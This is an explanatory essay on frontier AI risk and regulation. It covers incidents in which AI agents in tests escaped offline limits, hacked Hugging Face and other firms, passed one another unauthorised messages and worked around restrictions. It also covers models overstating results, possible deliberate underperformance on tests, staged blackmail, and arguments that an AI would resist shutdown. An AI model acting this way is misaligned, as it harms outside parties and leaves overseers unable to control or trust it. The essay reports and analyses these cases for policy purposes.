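Developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Part of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error to maximise a reward (Fortune, 2026). The reward only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can learn to earn it in ways nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a boat-racing game from a decade ago, in which an AI player kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race.

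Nobody can yet reliably check what aims a model has learned. Developers can watch what it does and read the reasoning it writes out, but a model that behaves well in a test may have learned what testers look for. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepts that alignment, the work of making AI behave as intended, is not yet good enough to prevent harm by itself. The company wants developers to write "safety cases", the structured arguments from evidence that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that these are hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

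A capable system with the wrong aims might also have reasons to resist correction. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Money, computing power and access to other systems also help with most goals. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warn that AI with undesirable goals could win people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself to other servers, until people could no longer control it.

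The evidence for this step comes mostly from staged tests. Anthropic placed frontier models in invented situations and found that some attempted blackmail or corporate espionage. In some of its more recent cases, agents altered records or hid a code change. The company reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. These results show that today's training can produce this behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how often it would happen in ordinary use.

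If AI did the research that produces its successors, people would have less time to notice mistakes. OpenAI's agents first left each other unauthorised messages on May 12, 2026, and the company published its full explanation 106 days later, on August 26. An investigation of that length ends well before the next model if models arrive a year apart, but if they arrived every three months, the next model would be finished before anyone understood the fault, and might have inherited it. People would probably also have to rely on AI to check the research, because there would be too much for them to read.

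Estimates of how likely this is depend on judgement. Scribner quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10%. A year earlier, Hubinger had been an internal reviewer of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. These estimates are compatible, because the report covered the models of summer 2025 and Hubinger was talking about systems that don't exist yet.

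### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most serious incident began in OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but it intended most of the agents to work separately and offline. The agents got round both restrictions. Senator Sanders' office reports in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that more than 1,000 agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

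The agents were trying to pass the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93% came from those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for answers on other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

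The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and login details for the company's messaging platform. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. The agents did not improve their scores. Many already had the answer they needed, but carried on because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark it.

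The agents' written reasoning is harder to dismiss than the damage. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but noted that it still served the goal. Another did not run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and a few destroyed things to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI staff had missed the early signs. One team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the staff who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise what the messages meant, and restarted the tests. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company linked it to the break-in the next day. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

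### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, said that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also began to monitor far more of its training and testing, which it estimated added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

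On September 20, after these changes, an agent in a training run reached the internet again. Its task was to search a stored copy of the web, but it sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, staff began to review it three minutes later, and they stopped the run after two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

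OpenAI reported no serious damage, but the incident undermined its argument that the training was safe. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training already penalised this kind of escape, and that the company decided to start over instead of resuming the run. OpenAI also delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that this model had become more persistent but had not met the company's standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

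### Anthropic, Meta and Google

The other companies' break-ins had a more ordinary cause, human error. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet during tests. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but someone had set up the test environment wrongly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One model uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. 北京商报 reports that two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

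On August 5 Meta disclosed a similar mistake by the same outside tester, Irregular. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Meta's model broke into another company and altered that company's internal systems. Google later confirmed three such cases from May. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that Google's model ended each intrusion after determining that the system belonged to a real company. Google had known about the cases since July but disclosed them only when the Wall Street Journal asked.

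Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes less dramatic but more varied behaviour. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Fortune reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

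Lawmakers have sometimes blurred the differences between these incidents. In a letter two days after Meta's disclosure, Senator Blunt Rochester called the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta break-ins the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models launching unauthorised attacks on real people and companies, and asked Meta how it tests whether its models would resist shutdown (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, announcing a bill to ban superintelligence, said all three companies had acknowledged their AI "escaping human control". That fairly describes what happened at OpenAI, but at Meta a tester had accidentally put the model online, and Irregular told Reuters that there had been no "sandbox escape" (a sandbox is a closed test environment).

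### How close is AI to building its successors?

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 23% without help in March and 46% in October. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

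The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it doesn't mean that AI does nearly half of OpenAI's research. Even if AI did 46% of all the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would still take 54% as long as before, making it only about 1.9 times as fast. At 90% the speed-up would be tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold, if computing power allowed. Most of the acceleration that worries people would therefore come from automating the last and probably hardest part of the work.

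In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested one of those harder parts by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence about the ability to invent one. The models also overstated their achievements in their write-ups, which suggests that supervising automated research by reading its reports may be unreliable.

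These findings are reasonably consistent. Agents are increasingly good at defined research tasks that take an afternoon, but were still poor at devising new methods. The disagreement is over how long that weakness will last. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who forecast AI progress, sharply shortened their timelines in November. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development a lot. Previously, even the most bullish of them put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

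Their main evidence is METR's estimate that AI has helped roughly double Anthropic's pace. That is one estimate for one company, and the Epoch AI test is a reason to doubt that the trend will continue to full automation. But a forecast can matter for policy without being probable. OpenAI notes that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the possibility of recursive self-improvement calls for "extreme caution".

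### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case against this whole view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, like electricity or the internet, because organisations are slow to change how they work, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

They also distinguish intelligence from power. A brilliant system may still be unable to do much if nobody gives it money, authority or access to important machinery. People decide how much of these to grant, and they will have capable AI tools to help them supervise. A company would not let a system run a factory until it had done well on smaller jobs, so a model that badly misread its instructions would usually fail early, when it could do little damage.

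On this view, a model can be safe without having perfect aims. Engineers already use limited permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs to manage unreliable components. Narayanan and Kapoor would put effort into these safeguards and into making society better able to absorb failures. They oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because a few tightly controlled systems would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

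Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has a different objection. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. Evolution gave humans and other social animals that urge because it helped them survive and reproduce, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. LeCun expects them to build safeguards into a system's objectives instead. He has also long argued that language models won't lead to human-level AI, since they reason and plan poorly and don't understand the physical world. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes his claim about reasoning hard to maintain, though his point about the physical world may still hold.

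### Were the incidents ordinary security failures?

Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can explain most of the incidents without rogue AI. Companies told models to hack, turned down their safeguards and, in several cases, accidentally connected them to the internet. Huo Jingnan of NPR called the Meta case "basically human error" in an interview published by WUWM (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company reviewed recent tests run inside its own sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems.

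OpenAI's investigation also supports this reading. In later tests, the instructions and software around its public models made them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The monitoring system it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's remedies have also been the ones Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend. It now trains its frontier models offline and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. The company took weeks to understand what its agents were doing in July, but its monitors needed 15 minutes in September.

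People who fear a loss of control have a good answer to part of this. Human error put the Meta and Anthropic models online, but OpenAI's agents got past restrictions that the company had tested. Some of those agents had written that the attack was probably not allowed. The September agent reached the internet despite new barriers and a training penalty for trying, which casts doubt on LeCun's hope that designers can rely on safeguards in the objective.

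The incidents also expose a gap in the argument that people will trust AI systems only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to prove itself in minor roles before anyone gives it power. OpenAI's research model had no role, and the company never intended to release it. OpenAI was still finding out what the model could do when it attacked Hugging Face. Limits on deployment can't help if a model gains access that nobody decided to give it.

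It is less clear that better monitoring will keep working. OpenAI finds a model easier to monitor when it writes out its intention to cheat, and much of the company's evidence about July came from agents that described their plans in plain words. A more capable model might reason less openly, or recognise when someone is watching.

OpenAI's account describes agents cheating on a test, not trying to take control from people, so the incidents are strong evidence that developers can't yet reliably predict or contain their models, but much weaker evidence that a future system would resist all correction. Sceptics would have to change their minds if serious escapes continued after companies installed the controls that sceptics recommend. Those who fear a loss of control should worry less if escapes became rarer as models grew much more capable over several generations.

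## How could a law define which systems it covers?

OpenAI never intended to release the research model that attacked Hugging Face, so a law covering only products on sale would have excluded it, while a law covering all AI would include spam filters. Lawmakers have tried to identify dangerous systems by comparing them with people, listing dangerous abilities, measuring training compute and looking at the size of the developer. They could also regulate an activity, such as automated AI research, or let officials designate models one at a time. Each approach would exclude some dangerous systems or cover some harmless ones, and such mistakes are more serious if the penalty is prison.

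### Better than people at what?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term, used it for any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets a similarly high threshold, while the two main bills in Congress set a much lower one.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the first of these bills in September 2025. It went to the Senate's commerce committee, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A year later, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their planned ban, defined superintelligence as AI that could either match people across a broad range of tasks or disempower humanity.

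The bill they unveiled on September 23, 2026 seems to be narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also describes a system that exceeds human ability rather than one that matches it.

| Text | Level compared with people | Range | Other conditions |
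|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Greatly exceeds | Virtually all domains of interest | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Matches or exceeds | Most domains or tasks | Must also work autonomously for long periods and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control |
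| Sanders–Casar summary, early September 2026 | Matches or exceeds | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | None, but AI able to disempower humanity also counts |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 23, 2026, as reported | Exceeds | Most domains or tasks | None, but AI able to destroy or disempower humanity also counts |

The Sanders–Casar summary counted systems that only match people as superintelligence, so in effect it proposed to ban AGI, and possibly less capable systems too. That may be sensible, since AGI could do the research that leads to superintelligence. But voters who support a ban on superintelligence might not realise how much this one would cover.

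### Would today's models count?

Whether the wording in the summary covers Claude Fable 5.2 depends partly on which people the court compares it with. Most adults can't write a working program, solve university mathematics problems or translate a contract into Korean, so the model easily matches an average adult across a broad range of tasks.

Professionals are a harder comparison, but the law might still cover the model. The government could point to METR's results on tasks that take people a day or more, and to Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis. The defence could reply that Fable 5.2 fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, but that argument would probably fail because "a broad range" doesn't mean all tasks or even most. A prosecutor would only need a long enough list of successes.

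A prosecutor could also quote people in the industry. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on the day Astra came out that it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Astra does qualify, it would match people across most mental work, which is more than the summary required.

Today's models have a better defence under the wording reported for the later bill, because they would have to beat people in most domains to be banned. But there is no agreed list of domains. Suppose a court used a list of 100 and found that a model beat people in 48, including mathematics. The model would be legal. If an expert then persuaded the court to count ten branches of mathematics separately, and the model won in all ten, it would beat people in 57 of 109 domains and become illegal.

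Bostrom's definition and the Statement's avoid this problem for now because today's models clearly fail at too many things. But they could fail to cover a dangerous system. A model might be far better than any person at hacking and AI research but mediocre at judging a poem, and so not meet the standard of "essentially all" cognitive tasks. A developer could also leave one ability weak on purpose. AI abilities are so uneven that a definition based on general superiority is likely to apply either too early or too late.

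### Lists of dangerous abilities

A law could define the systems it covers by the harm they can do, regardless of their general intelligence. The second test in the Sanders–Casar summary takes this approach. It covers AI with sufficient capabilities to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", and gives overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example. This wording describes what people fear, and it would not cover a highly capable but harmless mathematics program.

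Nobody can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government, so officials would have to infer it from lesser abilities, and experts disagree about which of those would be enough. "Undermining" is also much broader than "overthrowing". A model that writes persuasive propaganda might undermine a government a little, but few people would call it superintelligent.

The September 23 bill also refers to "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign that officials should watch for. This difference matters because current models may already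 have some of the characteristics. Frontier models have deceived people in staged tests, and an agent that can edit the program that runs it can arguably modify its own functions.

Weapons are the most workable part of the list because researchers can measure uplift, as they did in the biology trials, and a law could specify how much counts. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, took a similar approach. Its definition of a dual-use model covered serious risks such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to design biological weapons. The definition applied even if the developer had added safeguards to prevent misuse.

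Even a well-written list will leave something out. A list from 2023 might not have mentioned a thousand agents leaving each other unauthorised messages, and the next surprise could be just as hard to foresee.

### Counting computation

A developer can calculate training compute before building a model, which gives it a big practical advantage over any measure of ability. Compute also leaves little room for argument in court. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. According to Stan, the Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on "advanced AI", meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more.

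A simple formula gives a good estimate. For each token (fragment of text) in its training data, a model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × training tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

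That is nearly ten times the European line but 4% below the Californian one. The developer would cross the Californian line by adding about 1.7 trillion tokens, which would hardly change what the model could do. A developer who wanted to avoid the law could simply stop early. (Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only those.)

Developers also keep training a model after this main run. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text it learns from, so each token takes about eight operations per parameter instead of six. Training on 1.5 trillion such tokens would bring the same model's total to 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations. California's law would then cover it, because that law counts later training by the developer. If a law counted only the original run, a developer could move more of the training into later stages to stay under the threshold.

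Distillation creates a bigger gap. A developer trains a smaller model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher), which passes on much of the teacher's ability at lower cost. Suppose a student has 40 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens generated by the 400-billion-parameter model. Training the student takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below both thresholds. Generating the tokens takes another 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (two operations per teacher parameter for each token). The total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly above the European threshold.

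| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Original model after reinforcement learning | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes, barely |
| Student, counting only its own training | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Student, also counting the teacher's writing | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Yes, barely | No |
| Equally capable model built 32 months later | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

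So the student's status in Europe depends on whether regulators count the computing used to train and run the teacher. The AI Act's preamble says they should include the computing used to generate synthetic data, but it doesn't mention the much larger amount used to train the teacher. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 explicitly covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for distillation cost more than $5 million.

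The last row of the table shows the effect of better training methods. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, a developer could match the original model after 32 months with a sixteenth of the compute, which would be below even the European threshold.

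A fixed compute threshold can also become too strict. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which is now more than three years old, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Sanders–Casar pause would therefore cover a new model of that size even if it were no more dangerous than GPT-4. Lawmakers could raise the threshold to exempt such models or lower it to cover efficient new ones, but they cannot do both with a single threshold.

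Aguirre notes that the most capable systems need huge amounts of computation to run as well as to train. A company could get more from a model below the training threshold by letting it reason for longer or by running thousands of copies together. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. Biden's order had partly addressed this with a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

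These problems make compute a poor measure of danger, but it can still be a good way to decide which models to test. If a compute threshold covers a few harmless models, testing them would waste some of an inspector's time, but a ban would stop people from building them.

### Large developers and automated research

Some laws base coverage on the company as well as the model. California imposes its strictest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. Accountants can easily check a revenue threshold, and it spares universities and small firms that could not afford a compliance department.

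But a laboratory's revenue doesn't measure what it can build. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 to build safe superintelligence, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A threshold based on spending on computing would cover such a company sooner, but it would still miss a thief who stole a finished model or a small firm that modified an open-weight one.

A law could instead regulate an activity. Automated AI research is the obvious candidate because it might lead to recursive self-improvement. This would cover models of any size, including those a company uses only internally. The July statement by AI company employees refers to "automated AI development" but doesn't define it. OpenAI's own 2025 Preparedness Framework is more specific. It treats self-improvement as critical if AI research agents surpass human scientists, or if AI produces a model generation's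 worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

The measure of speed in OpenAI's framework would be hard to put into law. Companies decide what to call a generation, and officials could confirm that the pace had lasted several months only afterwards. AI research is also hard to separate from ordinary programming. When Claude found the setting that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs, it was both doing maintenance and helping to train the next model. A ban on all such work would forbid most of what engineers at these companies now do with AI. A requirement to report how much research AI does would be easier to write, because a vague boundary does less harm when companies only have to report.

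### Leaving the choice to officials

Legislators could let officials designate which systems a law covers, rather than define them precisely in the law itself. President Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), takes this approach. It directs several agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

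Officials can respond to what a model does, however much compute was used to train it, and raise the threshold as defences improve. Keeping the test secret also makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well or badly on it. But the order covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was dangerous in biology but unremarkable at hacking.

A company could also misjudge whether its model crosses a secret threshold, as heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* points out. The order lets developers ask the government while a model is still in development. Nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, so a company that guesses wrong has broken no rule. A secret threshold is tolerable in a voluntary scheme but would be unfair in a criminal law. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether officials were treating a political ally's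 model more gently than a critic's.

The EU combines a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with designation. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. This approach probably handles distillation and cheaper training better than a fixed threshold would, but it depends on the regulator having enough technical staff to notice models it has missed.

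### When the government calls all AI "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump made the vocabulary more confusing by signing Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". A week earlier, he had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call. Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'* that the new name was already a technical term with a different meaning.

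The executive order changes the federal government's term for AI to "super intelligence" but keeps the existing legal definition. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term until they are amended. According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, an online copy of the statute that defines AI, the definition covers a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The new term can therefore apply to software as simple as a spam filter.

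Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress and say whether it should replace the one in the statute, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Only Congress can change the statute. The deadline was November 28, and no draft appears to have become public by early December, although Kratsios could have met the deadline by submitting one privately.

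The renaming would not affect a ban that contained its own definition, because courts use the definition in the law they are applying. But it could cause trouble for a bill that used the word loosely, because voters might think a ban on "superintelligence" covered everything the government now calls by that name. Companies could also more easily explain away their stated ambitions to build super intelligence by saying they were only using the official term for AI. Wiley also expects a problem if federal terms differ from those in state laws and international standards.

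### "Can easily be modified"

The Sanders–Casar summary and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both cover AI that "can easily be modified" to have the forbidden abilities. Without such a phrase, a developer could train a model to refuse dangerous requests, declare it harmless and publish the weights, and others could then undo the training. A company could also sell a model and the tools that make it dangerous as separate products.

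But "easily" is vague. It might mean an afternoon's work for a hobbyist or a month's work for a well-funded laboratory. A law could make it precise by limiting the modification to 1% of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, this is 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 670,000 hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.3 million, which many companies but few hobbyists could afford. A dollar limit might be better, because 1% of a much larger training run could cost more than most companies have.

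Even if a law set a precise budget, a developer would still have to show that nobody could unlock a forbidden ability for $1.3 million, including by methods nobody had tried yet. Connecting a model to better software can also improve its results without further training. The developer might not know about that software, or it might not exist when the model is released.

### When a test decides what is legal

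Laws based on ability also depend on tests, which can underestimate what a model can do. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or only because the testers gave it poor instructions. It might also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Developers have little reason to search hard for an ability that would make their product illegal, so outside testers would be essential.

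Chance also affects test results. Suppose a law banned any model that completed at least half of 100 tasks, and a model had an independent 50% chance of completing each one. It would complete between 40 and 60 in about 95% of tests, so two honest laboratories could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same model. With 1,000 tasks, the range would narrow to about 47% to 53%, but good tasks are expensive, and a developer might train its next model on similar ones.

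Regulators in other fields deal with imperfect tests by leaving a margin for error or asking for more evidence when a result is close to the threshold. AI regulators could do the same if the result only triggered a review. But if it determined whether someone had committed a crime, prosecutors would have to prove the result beyond reasonable doubt, and a borderline score would rarely be enough.

### Vague laws and prison

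Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or try to get around the ban, and compare this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear regulators can measure how much of a uranium sample is the isotope used in weapons. Sanders and Casar's definition lacks an equivalent test, because regulators have no similar way to measure whether an AI model matches people across a broad range of tasks.

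Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and guess how much risk was too much. The Court also rejected the argument that a vague provision is valid because some cases clearly fall within it. A lawyer for an AI company would certainly cite this, because a definition of superintelligence that was unclear for other systems would not be valid just because a few systems obviously met it.

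Prosecutors could answer that criminal laws often depend on matters of degree, and that the Supreme Court upheld the criminal part of US antitrust law in *Nash v. United States* (1913) even though people had to estimate which restraints on trade were unreasonable. Requiring that the developer acted knowingly would also help, since it would protect people who made an honest mistake. The wording in the early summary still looks vulnerable, especially if the government used it against a model that was on sale before the law passed, though I have little confidence in that guess.

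Roll Call reports that Casar responded to the broader complaint that the bill goes too far by saying it would not pause all AI systems and by speaking of the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. A compute threshold does limit the pause, but the scope of the permanent ban remains unclear. The sponsors' plan for a new department is a better answer to the complaint, because the department could write rules that turn the bill's broad wording into specific tests, with technical advice from a board of experts. Legislators often leave details to an agency for this reason, but if a ban took effect before the agency had written its rules, developers would not have that guidance.

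California's law has a milder version of the same idea, requiring the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. An annual review is much better than a threshold that nobody has to revisit, though it may be too slow for a field that moves this fast.

A law could get closer to the precision Aguirre wants if the crime did not depend on the definition of superintelligence. It could ban training a model above a published compute threshold without permission, or defying an order to stop, and make both crimes. Developers could then tell in advance whether they were breaking the law. Officials would use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which models to allow, and could require a review of smaller models that worried them. Officials would sometimes be wrong, but a developer could appeal a refusal without first risking prison.

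## What would mandatory testing and speed limits involve?

If officials could test frontier models and block the dangerous ones, developers could keep building the rest. Anthropic, which would have to obey such rules, has proposed several versions since June, some much stricter than others.

### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026, together with Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by developers that had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

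Developers would have to test whether these models could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out serious cyberattacks or escape their developer's control. They would also have to test how far the models could automate AI research, since that could make the other risks grow faster. Each developer would have to publish a summary of the results and regular reports on its overall risks, and hire at least one qualified outside evaluator to publish a review. It would also have to protect its models from theft, including by its own staff.

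California and New York already require some of this disclosure. The main addition is a federal power to block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. He would limit the power to the four risks, have officials take account of an outside assessment, and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic has good reason to want such protections, because the Commerce Department forced two of its models offline that month.

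Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 13 minutes, while a fine of 1% of its revenue would be $400 million.

### The leaked bill and the FRONTIER Act

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

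It is hard to show that an unreleased model poses an "imminent" risk. Even if the model could teach a novice to make a dangerous virus, the first attack might be a year away, and nobody could say who would attempt it. The developer's lawyers could accept that the risk was real but deny that it was imminent.

Safety advocates judged the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, the main testing bill before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the Act in the House on July 23 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. Its sponsors took it from a broader package, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require developers to document their models, manage and reassess their risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size (sponsors' summary in Ripon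 Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). OpenAI supports the audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

Anthropic's draft would also require outside evaluators to assess frontier models, but Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it set no standards for those evaluators. They could certify themselves, and the companies could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

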